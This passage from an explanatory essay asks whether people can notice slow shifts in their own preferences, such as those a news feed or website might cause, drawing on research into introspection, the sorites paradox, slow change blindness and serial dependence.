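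This alternative matters for detecting influence because an accurate belief about oneself is as useful as introspection only while one's preferences stay the same. If an optimiser changes someone's preferences, introspection would reveal the new weights, but her existing belief would still describe the old ones.

### Differences between people, and the value of confidence

Individual accuracy varied widely around the average. Some participants described their choices almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. Differences in how people chose, how well the models fitted them and how well they understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Reasoning ability, attention and people's ratings of their own capacity for insight did not reliably predict accuracy.

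Confidence in a particular report might be more informative than a general belief in one's own insight, but one paper found that people were about as confident in a domain where their reports were less accurate. *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) had participants choose 14 times among three options with six attributes each, report how they weighted the attributes, and rate their confidence in those weights. In one study they chose among jobs, homes, romantic partners or colleges, and in another among songs. The average correlation between reported and inferred weights was between 0.48 and 0.51 in the first four domains and 0.39 for songs, while average confidence was between 78 and 82 in the first four and 78 for songs.

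That comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show whether the more confident people within a group were also more accurate, and neither team's main results include that analysis. Morris and colleagues cite other research in which people were often more confident when their choices were better, but being sure of a choice is different from being sure of the reasons for it. For now, confidence in one's own explanation is a poor guide to whether it is right.

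Cash and Oppenheimer's correlations are much lower than those of Morris and colleagues, but they measure something different, namely whether people who report caring more than others about an attribute also give it more weight than others do. The method is also noisy. Simulated participants who chose exactly according to their reported weights reached correlations of only 0.59 to 0.65, so the real participants were not far below the practical maximum. The gap was wider on another measure, where reported and inferred weights predicted different choices 14% to 17% of the time for real participants but only 6% to 7% for simulated ones.

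### From knowing one's reasons to noticing a change

Knowing what matters to you now is different from knowing that it has changed, a distinction Nisbett and Wilson themselves drew about attitudes. The study by Morris and colleagues couldn't test awareness of change, because its models assumed that each person's weights stayed the same throughout the session.

Suppose a renter uses a website that earns more from homes with expensive kitchens, and whose operator tests which photographs and articles make users care about kitchens. On a scale from 0 to 1, she gives kitchens a weight of 0.2 in January and 0.6 in December. In December she says, correctly, that she chose her new flat largely for its kitchen. Knowing this doesn't mean she knows that she used to care far less about kitchens, or why she cares now. If she tries to remember, her present preference is likely to bias her answer, just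 as people's present attitudes biased their recall of past ones.

If she had written down her weights in January, she could compare the two reports and see the change, though both would contain some error. In the home studies, reported and inferred weights differed by 0.12 to 0.13 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the errors in her two reports were independent and about that size, the reports would typically differ by about 0.18 even if her weights had not changed. A shift of 0.4 would probably stand out, but a shift of 0.1 would not. Her errors might be larger for the attributes she cares about most, because the average includes many attributes that people ignored and could easily report as zero. The errors might also partly cancel out if she overstates her interest in kitchens both times.

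Cash and Oppenheimer provide some evidence on how stable such reports are. They had 239 people choose among homes and report how much weight they gave each feature, then do both again one to two days later with a new set of homes. The reported weights from the two occasions correlated at 0.76 on average, but weights inferred from the choices correlated at only 0.47. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of the difference to people applying their preferences inconsistently.

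Because reports are fairly stable, a large difference between the renter's January and December reports is less likely to be chance. But the reports may be stable because people are describing a fixed idea of themselves, which could persist after the way they choose has changed. If the renter has always thought of herself as someone who cares about location, she might say so in both months even though kitchens have come to matter more in her choices. The matching reports would then falsely reassure her, and only a record of her choices would reveal the change.

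Even if both reports were accurate, they would not show what caused the difference. The website might have changed her preferences, or she might have taken up cooking. Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that comes closer to this problem, in which researchers change how people choose in a way the participants would be unlikely to predict, for example with subtle visual cues, and then ask them how their choices changed. They propose it as a test of introspection, since participants could not get the right answer from a general theory. It would also test whether people can detect a change that someone else has caused in them, at least over the length of an experiment.

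## The view that there may be no exact moment to notice

The renter's January and December reports could not show which day she became someone who chooses a home for its kitchen. Even a daily record might not, because there may have been no such day. If a change consists of steps that are each too small to matter, any date for it depends partly on where someone draws the line, so a person who cannot name the date has not necessarily forgotten or missed anything.

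### One grain at a time

Philosophers call this problem the sorites paradox, after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. If you remove one grain from a heap of a million grains of wheat, a heap remains, since a single grain can't make the difference. The same reasoning applies to each grain you remove after that, so you must eventually call one grain a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the argument also works in reverse. One grain is not a heap, and adding a grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap either.

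The argument requires a series in which neighbouring items barely differ, and a word that clearly applies at one end but not at the other. The example of the woman with the news feed has both. In week 0 she rates the policy at 35 and opposes it. The feed adds half a point each week, which is too small a change to stop anyone being an opponent. So she still opposes the policy in week 1 and, by the same reasoning, in every week up to week 60, when she rates it at 65 and would gladly sign a petition in its favour.

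If we start from week 60 and work backwards, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that she was a supporter all along. She would also believe this if she had inferred her past attitude from her present one, but the reasoning here doesn't depend on any mistake about her past ratings. Someone with a written record of every rating could still be unable to fault any single step.

### The date depends on the line

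The obvious remedy is to state a line. Her trend in week *t* is 35 + 0.5*t*, so it reaches a line at *L* in week

*t = (L − 35) / 0.5 = 2(L − 35)*

A line at 45 gives week 20, a line at 50 gives week 30, and a line at 55 gives week 40. Each date is exact and correct for its line, but moving the line by one point moves the date by two weeks. Nothing in her opinions makes 50 the right place for the line. The middle of the scale is a natural choice, but someone could reasonably say that she stopped being an opponent at 45, when she no longer minded the policy, or became a supporter at 55, when she began to want it.

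The more gradual the influence, the more the date of the change depends on where someone chose to draw the line. If her rating had climbed by 10 points a week, it would have gone from 45 to 55 in one week instead of twenty, and few people would care which line was used to date the change.

That decision can favour one side in an argument. Suppose the operator of her feed began selecting stories more aggressively in week 25. A critic who draws the line at 55 can say she became a supporter after the new policy came in. The operator can draw it at 45 and reply that she became one five weeks before it began. Neither date shows whether the new policy moved her, because her ratings rose at the same speed before and after it.

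### An exact moment that nobody can know

Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, hold that there is a right line even when nobody has stated one. In their view, vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. There is a last week in which the woman opposes the policy, and the sorites argument fails because one of its steps is simply false. Timothy Williamson, the best-known recent defender of this view, explains why nobody can find the false step. Suppose that, in the ordinary sense of the word, she opposes the policy in week 29 and no longer opposes it in week 30. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

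1. A person knows something only if they are not right merely by luck.
2. Her opinions in weeks 29 and 30 are so alike that anyone who judges that she opposes the policy in week 29 would just as readily judge that she opposes it in week 30.
3. In week 30 that judgement would be wrong. Someone who makes it about week 29 is therefore right by luck, and doesn't know it.
4. In general, someone can know that she opposes the policy in a given week only if she also opposes it in the neighbouring weeks. Williamson calls a rule of this kind a margin for error principle.
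5. To know that she crossed between weeks 29 and 30, someone would have to know that she opposed the policy in week 29. By step 4, that would require her to oppose it in week 30 as well, and she doesn't.

Measuring her opinion more precisely would not help, because the position of the boundary is also unknown. Williamson thinks the position depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word. Nobody knows all those dispositions, or how they combine to fix a boundary.

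Her position may be unknowable for many weeks. If the boundary were at 50 and judgements needed a margin of 5 points, people could know up to week 20 that she opposed the policy, and from week 40 that she no longer did. During the twenty weeks between, she would be on one side of the boundary or the other, but nobody, including her, could know which.

Even the view's defenders grant that it is hard to believe. It seems odd that millions of people could have fixed a boundary for "opponent" to the nearest half-point without ever agreeing on one. Those who believe in hidden boundaries also disagree about why they are hidden. Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, criticised the appeal to margins for error, and Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, replied that Sorensen had identified the wrong principles.

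Other critics accept that knowledge is often inexact but doubt that it always needs a margin for error. Mahtani (2008) argues in *Williamson on inexact knowledge* that the principle fails where the quantity being judged could not easily have been different. That exception may not apply here, since a different headline or a better night's sleep could easily have changed the woman's opinion a little. Cohen (2023) responds to a related argument of Williamson's in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, holding that margins limit what a person learns from one inexact perception, not everything the person knows. If so, the woman might learn more accurately from many separate ratings how strongly she opposed the policy in a given week, but she still would not learn from them where opposition ends.

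### No single true moment

Most philosophers who work on vagueness attribute it to the meanings of words, not to our ignorance. Speakers have never settled exactly what a word like "opponent" covers. One group, the supervaluationists, hold that such a word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and that a statement using it is true if it is true under all of them.

If any line from 45 to 55 is acceptable, then it is true that the woman opposed the policy in week 10 and no longer did in week 50, because every acceptable line gives those answers. It is also true that she crossed the line in some week, because she crosses every acceptable line. But "she crossed in week 30" is true with the line at 50 and false with the line at 52, so overall it is neither true nor false. The same goes for every other week from 20 to 40, so no statement that she crossed in a particular week is true.

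Critics find this hard to accept because if something happened in some week, there must ordinarily be a particular week in which it happened. The theory also seems to replace one sharp boundary with two, one at each end of the unclear stretch. If 45 is an acceptable line and 44.9 is not, then the unclear stretch starts exactly in week 20, which is no easier to believe than an exact crossing in week 30.

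Degree theorists say instead that truth comes in degrees. As the woman's rating rises from 45 to 55, "she opposes the policy" might fall steadily from fully true to fully false, losing 0.05 a week for twenty weeks. In week 30 it would be half true. Under a common rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, if the second part of an if-then statement is less true than the first, the statement falls short of full truth by the difference. "If she opposes it in week 30, she opposes it in week 31" is therefore 0.95 true. Every step in the sorites argument is at least 0.95 true, which explains why each one seems acceptable, but twenty losses of 0.05 take the conclusion from true to false.

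Somebody has to choose the numbers in this arithmetic, and nothing about the woman shows that her opposition begins to fade at 45 rather than 43, or that it fades evenly.

The dispute affects what it means to say that she failed to notice when she changed. On Williamson's view she missed a fact that nobody could have known, while on the other views there was no such fact to miss. Either way, it is unfair for a researcher to mark the dates people give as right or wrong against a single week without having told them which cutoff to use.

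### How judgement switches along the way

People change their answers whether or not there is an exact boundary. If an interviewer asked the woman every week whether she still opposed the policy, she would say yes at first and no by the end, so she would have to switch at some point. The philosopher Diana Raffman proposed in 1994 that the switch also changes how a person judges the cases just before it. Someone who has judged each item in a series to be blue and then judges one to be green is inclined to judge the previous few green as well, though she said they were blue moments ago. Raffman called this a backward spread.

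Suppose the woman tells the interviewer in week 32 that she opposes the policy, and in week 33 that she no longer does. If the interviewer then reads out what she said about the policy in week 31, she may hear it as the view of someone who had already changed her mind. She would then date the change to before week 31, even though her answer didn't change until week 33. Her memory need not be at fault, since she could remember every word she said in week 31 and still classify it differently.

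The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that this explains only how speakers behave and leaves the paradox untouched, since the paradox is about heaps and colours, regardless of who is looking at them. That matters less when the question is what people notice about themselves. An experimenter could easily test the proposal by taking people along a series, stopping them as soon as they switch, and asking again about the previous few items. If there is a backward spread, they should take back some of their earlier answers. But a series of colours takes minutes, and someone whose opinion shifts over a year may not remember any previous items clearly enough to reclassify them.

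Raffman later argued that a vague word has many permissible stopping places. A competent speaker going down a series of ages from 60 to 20 may stop calling ballerinas old at 33, 32, or 31 and a half, and none of these is a mistake. If the same holds for opinions, the woman could date her change to week 28 and her sister to week 34, and both could be using the word correctly, though a friend who said week 2 would be wrong.

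### Acceptable steps to an unacceptable place

So far the question has been what to call someone at each point in a series. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, asked instead whether a person should keep taking the steps. As White (2015) describes the case in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, a man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same to him. Each week he may either leave the dial alone or turn it up by one and receive $10,000. He may never turn it down.

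Each week he has good reason to turn the dial, since he will feel no worse and will be $10,000 richer. But if he turns it every week, he will end up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would give back all the money to have the device switched off. He prefers each setting to the one before it, all the way up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. He can therefore reach a setting he would never have agreed to, even though he had no reason to refuse any single step.

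Several philosophers, including Quinn, think the man turning the dial should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. White objects that this doesn't explain what goes wrong when he makes no plan, trusts himself to stop in time and never does. Sergio Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that his mistake is in the whole pattern of choices and need not be in any one of them. A life reasonably free of pain is a vague goal, so no particular turn of the dial defeats it, just as no particular hour at the desk is essential to writing a book. White thinks this answer is incomplete, and would judge each choice against the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not the man made one.

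On either account, a person can conclude that a series of steps went wrong without knowing which step was the mistake. Likewise, the woman might have refused in week 0 to let anyone turn her into a supporter of the policy, even though she had no objection to any single week's news. She can complain about where she ended up without identifying the story that changed her mind.

But her case is worse than the self-torturer's in two ways. He knows from the start where the dial leads and decides each week whether to turn it, while she doesn't know there is a dial. His standard of judgement also stays the same, so he can tell from the pain that he has gone too far, whereas the feed changes the opinions she would use to judge the result. By week 60 she may be content with her view of the policy, but that isn't evidence that she would have agreed to the change beforehand.

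Quinn's set-up also lets the man try out different settings at the start of each week, before the dial goes back to where it was. He learns nothing by comparing this week's setting with last week's, but he will eventually learn a great deal by comparing it with 0. The woman can't go back to week 0 in this way.

### Why people report a moment anyway

People readily name an exact moment when they changed, which is odd if gradual changes often have none. This may be partly because people infer when they decided something from what happened afterwards, even when it happened only a fraction of a second later.

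Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to say when they had decided to make a simple movement. In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, Banks and Isham (2009) tested where such reports come from. In their first experiment, they played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people acted, which made the action seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, people placed the decision after their muscles had begun the movement, which can't be right if the decision caused the movement.

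In the second experiment, people watched their own hand on video. When the picture lagged by 120 milliseconds, they reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than when it didn't. Banks and Isham conclude that people largely infer the time of the decision from the apparent time of the action. The reports shifted by only about a third of the lag, so people did not rely only on seeing the hand, which they could also feel moving.

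Later events may affect what people think they chose, as well as when they think they chose it. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, participants quickly picked one of several options in their heads, and then one option, selected at random, stood out. When it stood out very soon after they felt they had chosen, they said it was the one they had picked more often than chance would predict. An event that seemed to come after the choice had influenced the choice itself or what participants believed they had chosen.

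These experiments concern trivial choices and very short intervals, so their numbers can't safely be applied to a change that took a year. Sociologists have found something similar over longer periods in the stories religious converts tell.

In 1965, John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied converts to the Unification Church, who described troubled lives that came to a turning point. Lofland and Stark made that turning point a stage in their theory of conversion. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, suspects that they mistook the structure of a good story for the structure of the process. A story needs a problem at the start and usually has a moment when everything becomes clear. Converts already know how their story ends, and they pick out the events that lead there. They could pick out different events from the same life to explain a divorce.

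Snow and Machalek's *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983) draws on the year and a half Snow spent among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. He found that converts regularly redescribed their earlier lives in light of their new beliefs. One couple said they had thought they were happily married, but could now see the barriers between them. Knowing the converts also led Snow to think that some of what they said about their past was exaggerated or made up, though he and Machalek didn't believe they meant to deceive anyone.

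The most useful evidence is that whether converts describe a turning point depends on the group they joined. James Beckford found in 1978 that Jehovah's Witnesses described recognising the truth gradually, with no sudden revelation. According to McKinnon, this reflects the Witnesses' theology, which gives the main role to the organisation that teaches them. Erin Johnston found that modern pagans often said they had "always" been that way, although most had previously been active in another religion. If people learn from their group how to describe a conversion, a convert's account of a turning point is partly evidence about the group.

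The stories might instead differ because Witnesses really do change slowly, as months of study would lead one to expect, while converts to other groups change fast. McKinnon notes that researchers who compare groups have mostly explained the differences this way. Interviews with people who have already converted can't show which explanation is right, because the stories would be the same under both. Researchers would need to follow people from before they joined, and few have records from that early.

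Recruiters don't treat the moment of conversion as the end of the process. Snow and Machalek report that the Unification Church followed a powerful first experience with a series of workshops, and that a Nichiren Shoshu leader thought the real test came after a new member had received the sacred scroll. A convert who sincerely dates the change to one evening may be leaving out the weeks of influence that made it last.

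### Some changes are abrupt

None of this shows that people always invent the moments they report. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, found a way to check such reports. Five people watched a brief display of dots, some drifting left or right and the rest moving at random. They said which way the dots were drifting, then set a clock hand to the moment they felt they had decided.

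The researchers assumed that the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a limit for "left" or "right", and that reaching the limit is the decision. Two numbers govern the process: *κ*, which sets how quickly evidence builds up for a given strength of motion, and *B*, the amount of evidence a person needs. The team estimated both from the reported times alone. They then used them to predict how often each person would answer "right", from the formula

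*P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Bκ(C − C₀)))*

where *C* is the strength of the motion, negative for leftward, and *C₀* is any lean the person has towards one side. For four of the five people, the predictions fitted the answers well. If these four had made up their times afterwards from how hard each display felt, the times should not have predicted their accuracy so closely. The researchers tried this with invented times that also rose with difficulty, and these did much worse unless they were almost identical to the real ones.

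The result is compatible with Banks and Isham. Fitting the model to the reports required adding a constant delay for each person, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.79 seconds among the four, though the display lasted only 0.8 seconds. People's reports could therefore track which decisions came sooner and still be wrong about when any of them happened. The fifth person's reports predicted nothing, so some people may lack this ability.

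The people in this study also had to choose between left and right, which gave their thinking a natural end. Some changes of view also end in a decision, such as when a juror settles on a verdict or a party member decides to leave. Nobody asked the woman with the news feed to decide anything, and her opinion could go from 35 to 65 without her making up her mind.

We can roughly distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one by checking how much its date depends on where we draw the line. If a single documentary had taken her from 35 to 65 in an evening, lines at 45, 50 and 55 would all give that evening. In her actual case, they give weeks 20, 30 and 40. When any reasonable line gives nearly the same date, there is a moment worth looking for, though the scatter in real answers makes even a sudden change hard to date exactly.

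### The two ends still differ

A blurred boundary still leaves clear cases on either side, including some close to it. Nobody can say which hair's loss made a man bald, but his friends can see that he has gone bald. The sorites argument is a paradox only because a word like "bald" plainly applies at one end of the series and plainly does not at the other.

On all the leading theories of vagueness, the woman can have changed her view even if she can't say when, so it is a mistake to tell her otherwise. Williamson's margin for error prevents knowledge close to the boundary but permits it further away. On the supervaluationist view, every acceptable way of drawing the line has her opposing the policy in week 0 and supporting it in week 60. On the degree view, it is fully true that she opposed it in week 0 and fully true that she supported it in week 60.

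She can also find out what changed her without finding an exact moment, because a comparison with similar readers gives the same answer wherever anyone draws the line between opposing and supporting the policy. If asked when she changed, she can say that she opposed the policy until about week 20 and supported it from about week 40. Anyone who wants a narrower answer has to specify where that line falls.

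## Whether a change is harder to notice because it is slow

The woman with the news feed had a change to notice, even if it had no exact date, but she may have missed it because it came half a point at a time. Psychologists have studied this mostly in vision, where they can control how fast something changes and immediately ask people what they saw.

### Watching a picture change

A sudden change in a picture is usually easy to see because it makes one spot flicker, and the flicker draws attention. If the screen goes blank for a moment while the picture changes, the whole scene flickers and people often miss the change. Psychologists call this change blindness, and at first they produced it only with an interruption, such as a blank screen, a blink or a cut in a film.

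*Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) tested whether slowness could have the same effect. People watched photographs dissolve into altered versions over 12 seconds. In one experiment an object appeared or vanished, and in the other something changed colour. Participants knew there would be a change, searched for it, and clicked where they thought it had happened. A second group saw the first picture for just over 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. The table shows how many changes people located. It also includes nine people who saw one picture replace the other instantly, and a group who saw only one picture and guessed what might change.

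| | Instant change, no blank | Change during a blank | Gradual change | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 97% | 57% | 64% | 16% |
| Colours | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

Gradual changes were much harder to find than instant ones made in full view. This is slow change blindness, the failure to see a large visible change because it happens gradually. If participants who missed a change guessed as well as the guessing group, then participants saw only about 14% of the gradual colour changes.

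Gradual changes were not clearly harder to find than changes hidden by a blank. The difference for objects could easily be due to chance, and the difference for colours was only just statistically significant, with 12 people in each group. Simons and his co-authors suspected that gradual changes to objects were easier to spot because a half-faded chimney is transparent and looks wrong, while a half-changed colour looks normal.

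The comparison with the blank screen is the more useful one for someone looking back on their own views, who also has to compare two separate states. Simons and colleagues suggest that people who expected a blank tried to remember the first picture, while people watching a gradual change expected it to catch their eye. One participant in a pilot study realised that she was missing the changes, and began memorising each picture at the start, shutting her eyes, and opening them at the end to compare.

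### Faces that changed expression

People pay closer attention to faces than to the colours in a photograph. Laloyaux, Devue and colleagues (2007), in *Undetected changes in visible stimuli influence subsequent decisions*, showed 49 students eight scenes with actors and asked them to memorise the faces. In four of the scenes, one actor's expression changed over 12 seconds, from neutral to emotional or the reverse. After each scene, the students picked the face they had seen from five versions, ranging from the first expression to the last, and rated their confidence. At the end, the researchers asked four increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd or had changed.

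Thirty-five students noticed nothing, although the researchers counted even a vague sense of something strange as noticing. These students still responded differently to the changing faces. They most often picked the correct version of a face that had stayed the same, but when a face had changed, they most often chose the version three-quarters of the way to the final expression and were less confident in their choices. They thought all the faces had been still photographs, so they had no apparent reason to be less sure of some than of others.

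Laloyaux and colleagues infer that the students updated their memory of the face without knowing it. They also report a reviewer's simpler explanation. All five versions had appeared on the screen, so the task was harder and the students may have guessed more often, which would favour the middle of the range. If the students also remembered the last few seconds best, their choices would lean towards the end, as the actual choices did. Researchers also disagree about whether people register changes they can't report. Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri criticised earlier claims that people do, but Laloyaux and colleagues think the effects remain after correcting for the likely biases.

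Even if the students did register the change, it would have helped them little, because they felt less sure of their memory but attributed this to themselves rather than to the faces. Someone whose opinions have drifted might also feel unsure what they think about an issue, but people feel unsure for many reasons.

An experiment by Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson, which Laloyaux and colleagues describe, gives better evidence that memory can update to match a change people don't notice. They rotated a scene one degree at a time, with a brief blank between views, and half the participants were still unaware of the rotation at 48 degrees. But when the scene jumped back to its original angle after an unnoticed turn of 20 or 30 degrees, most people noticed the jump. If they had still remembered the original view, its return should have looked like no change.

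### Lost, or never compared?

One explanation of slow change blindness is that people have no memory of the earlier state to compare with the present one. They may never have stored it, or each new view may have overwritten the last, as the rotating scene suggests.

Another possibility is that people store both states but don't compare them. This happens with sudden changes hidden by an interruption. In a 2004 study that Laloyaux and colleagues describe, people who had missed an object's replacement could still pick out both the old object and the new one more often than chance. If people miss slow changes for the same reason, prompting them to compare the two states might be enough to reveal the change.

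In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) tested what people retain from a slow change. Each participant watched a 20-second video in which a large area, such as a floor or a car, changed colour over 16 seconds, for example from yellow to orange. The researchers then hid the picture for about a second, showed it again with the area in a colour they chose, and asked whether that colour matched the one shown just before the picture was hidden.

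Some participants saw a plain grey cover, which leaves very short-lived visual memories intact. Others saw a busy cartoon, which disrupts those memories, so people have to rely on more durable ones. In the second of three experiments, the researchers then asked 417 people whether they had noticed any changes during the video. Seven described the colour change and seven gave unclear answers. The other 96.6% missed it, even though they had just answered a question about the area that changed.

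After the grey cover, people accepted the final colour as a match more often than the first colour. After the cartoon, they accepted the two about equally often. They were much less likely to accept a very different colour, such as purple after a change from yellow to orange, so they were not simply guessing.

In the third experiment, 308 people watched videos in which the colour stayed the same. After the cartoon, they were about as likely to accept the colour they had looked at for 20 seconds as a similar one that had never appeared. Their durable memory was evidently too coarse to distinguish the two.

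Frey and colleagues conclude that people had a precise memory that new images kept replacing and a lasting memory that was too vague to help. Comparing the two memories would not have revealed the change. The study therefore fits overwriting better, at least for the short-lived memory, and does not support the idea that people store both states and fail to compare them. However, the difference between the two covers was statistically reliable in the first experiment but not in the second, so it is not entirely secure.

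The researchers also suggest a test that could prove them wrong. People can distinguish yellow from purple using the lasting memory, so they should notice a slow change between those colours. If they missed that too, a failure to compare would again be a plausible explanation.

### When the present looks like the past

A third explanation is that people misperceive the present. In serial dependence, what someone sees now is biased towards what they saw a short time ago. This usually helps, because most objects keep their colour from one moment to the next and small variations tend to come from the light. But when an object really is changing, the same bias makes it look more like it did before.

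Frey and Whitney (2026), in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, tested this with a cartoon couch that slowly changed hue. In their first experiment, 197 people each watched it once, for a random time of up to 40 seconds, then chose its final colour from a colour wheel. They didn't know the couch could change. Most chose a colour the couch had passed through earlier, and the average error was 14 degrees of hue.

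The error in the colours people chose grew by about 0.32 degrees for every degree the couch's colour changed, and by 0.66 degrees in a second experiment with other hues and 198 new people. A constant delay of a few seconds in perception would have produced the same error however long people watched. Those who watched for the full 40 seconds chose colours the couch had shown about 13 seconds earlier in the first experiment and 27 seconds earlier in the second.

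Averaging could also produce a growing error. Someone who reported the average of all the colours they had seen would choose the one halfway through the change, so their error would grow by half a degree for every degree of change. Frey and Whitney reject this explanation because, in the second experiment, the couch stayed on the screen for two seconds after it stopped changing, while people read the question. People could see the right answer, so they had little reason to report an average.

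In a third experiment, with 185 people, the couch suddenly became a boat of the same colour as the question appeared. Serial dependence weakens when one object replaces another, so if it caused the error, the error should have shrunk. The average error fell from 18 degrees to under 6, and no longer grew reliably with the length of the change. If people had been sticking to the first colour they saw, they should have done so for the boat as well. But the error may instead have shrunk because the boat's sudden appearance made people look afresh at everything about it.

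In the second experiment, only 43 of the 198 people (22%) said they had noticed the couch change colour. Among those who noticed, the reported colour moved by 0.77 degrees for every degree of real change. Among the rest, it moved by only 0.18 degrees, which was not reliably different from zero, so they reported a couch that had hardly changed. The bias may have hidden the change from them, or the people who noticed may have done so for some other reason and then judged the colour more carefully. The researchers can't tell which, because they don't know when those people noticed.

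Twelve people who repeated the task many times in a laboratory still erred towards the past, even though they knew the colour would change. Their errors were smaller, averaging about 3 degrees, but the researchers measured hue differently in this experiment, so the figures are not directly comparable. Paying closer attention may not help either, since earlier research found that attention strengthens serial dependence.

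Of the three explanations, serial dependence has the most direct support from the 2026 study. After the grey cover, people accepted a colour from the middle of the change as readily as the final one, as they would if their memory blended the last several seconds. The 2024 results are also compatible with serial dependence. However, Haley Frey led both studies, and other laboratories have not yet tested the couch results.

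Serial dependence makes the present look more like the past. People make the opposite error when they reconstruct old attitudes, but both errors make a change look smaller. The effect that Frey and Whitney measured extends back about 20 seconds, however, so it can't by itself hide a change that takes sixty weeks.

### From colours to conduct

The best-known attempt to show the same effect in moral judgement has not held up. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that, in four laboratory studies, participants whose job was to catch other people cheating were less likely to object when someone's behaviour worsened gradually than when it worsened all at once.

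In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote that he no longer stands by the claims of the 2009 paper. His statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers report on the data behind papers they wrote with Francesca Gino. He had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. The 2009 paper is no longer good evidence for the effect, though one failed replication doesn't prove that the effect is absent.

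Even a successful replication would not have shown whether the watchdogs noticed the decline. As in a sorites series, each act would have been barely worse than one they had already let pass, so they might have seen the decline but found no point at which to object. An optimiser could gain from small steps whether or not its target noticed the change.

The same ambiguity affects research on people's own cheating. Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* summarises an experiment in which some people's opportunities to cheat started small and grew. They cheated at twice the rate of people in the other conditions. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) attributes similar escalation partly to moral disengagement, in which people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. A person who makes excuses has presumably noticed something to excuse. These results therefore suggest that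 people will go further by small steps, but not that they fail to notice how far they have gone.

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Less trivial judgements shifted in the same way. When threatening faces became rare, people more often judged neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they more often rejected innocuous ones.

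The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it in advance, and when they instructed and paid them to resist it. Like the people in the laboratory who knew that the couch would change colour, these participants could not correct a shift just by knowing that it might occur.

The mix of cases caused the shift in judgement in these experiments, so they don't show that slow changes are harder to notice than fast ones. They do show why trying to monitor your own values may fail. Suppose a man watches for signs that he is becoming less tolerant of rudeness, while the worst examples gradually disappear from his feed. He may still condemn about as many posts as before and conclude that his standard hasn't moved, though he now condemns posts he would once have ignored. He would find out only by judging some of the old posts again.

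### Twenty-four days with an imaginary medicine

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on whether people notice when a cause becomes stronger or weaker. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, asked people to imagine taking a medicine that might affect their pain. On each of 24 imaginary days, participants learned whether they had taken it, predicted whether they would be in pain, and then found out. The 186 people in the final analysis did this twice, once with the imaginary days about 15 seconds apart and once on their phones, with one imaginary day per real day.

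The researchers measured the medicine's effect as

*ΔP = P(pain with the medicine) − P(pain without it)*

In one half of the sequence, pain was equally likely with or without the medicine, a difference of 0. In the other half, pain followed on five days in six with the medicine and one in six without it, a difference of 0.67. Some participants saw the half with no difference first, and the rest saw it second.

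At the end, the researchers asked participants how the medicine had affected pain when they first started using it and more recently. In both versions, the two answers differed in the right direction on average, though the difference was clearer when the whole sequence took a few minutes. Participants may have guessed from the questions that something had changed, but the questions didn't indicate whether the medicine had become stronger or weaker.

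People did not seem to work this out from memories of particular days. Each day had its own picture, such as a gym or a flower shop, and the researchers showed the pictures again and asked what had happened on each day. The difference between the two halves, calculated from these answers, was 0.17 in the short version, compared with a true difference of 0.67. In the 24-day version it was 0.04, which was not reliably different from zero. People could therefore report how the medicine's effect had changed even though they no longer remembered what had happened on most of the days.

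This is a problem for any theory in which people keep only a current estimate. Many standard models of learning adjust one number after each experience and discard the old value, so a learner of that kind could not say that anything had changed. Rottman and Zhang's participants must have kept something more, perhaps a rough summary of how things stood at the beginning. If people keep similar summaries of their own opinions, they could notice a change without remembering any conversation or article that contributed to it.

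The study is weaker evidence about slow influence than its 24-day length suggests. The medicine's effect changed in one step at the midpoint, so the experiment tested memory over a long period but not sensitivity to gradual change. Participants also made a prediction every day and learned at once whether it was right, feedback that people don't get on their opinions. And the researchers told them to compare the beginning with the end. Even people who can make that comparison when asked may never think to make it on their own.

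### How values differ from couches

Frey and Whitney's participants looked at one object for up to 40 seconds without a break, but hardly anyone watches their own values like that. The woman with the news feed may go for weeks without thinking about what she believes, and when the subject comes up she finds she already has an opinion. She is more like the people who saw a blank screen between two pictures, because she has to compare what she thinks now with what she remembers thinking.

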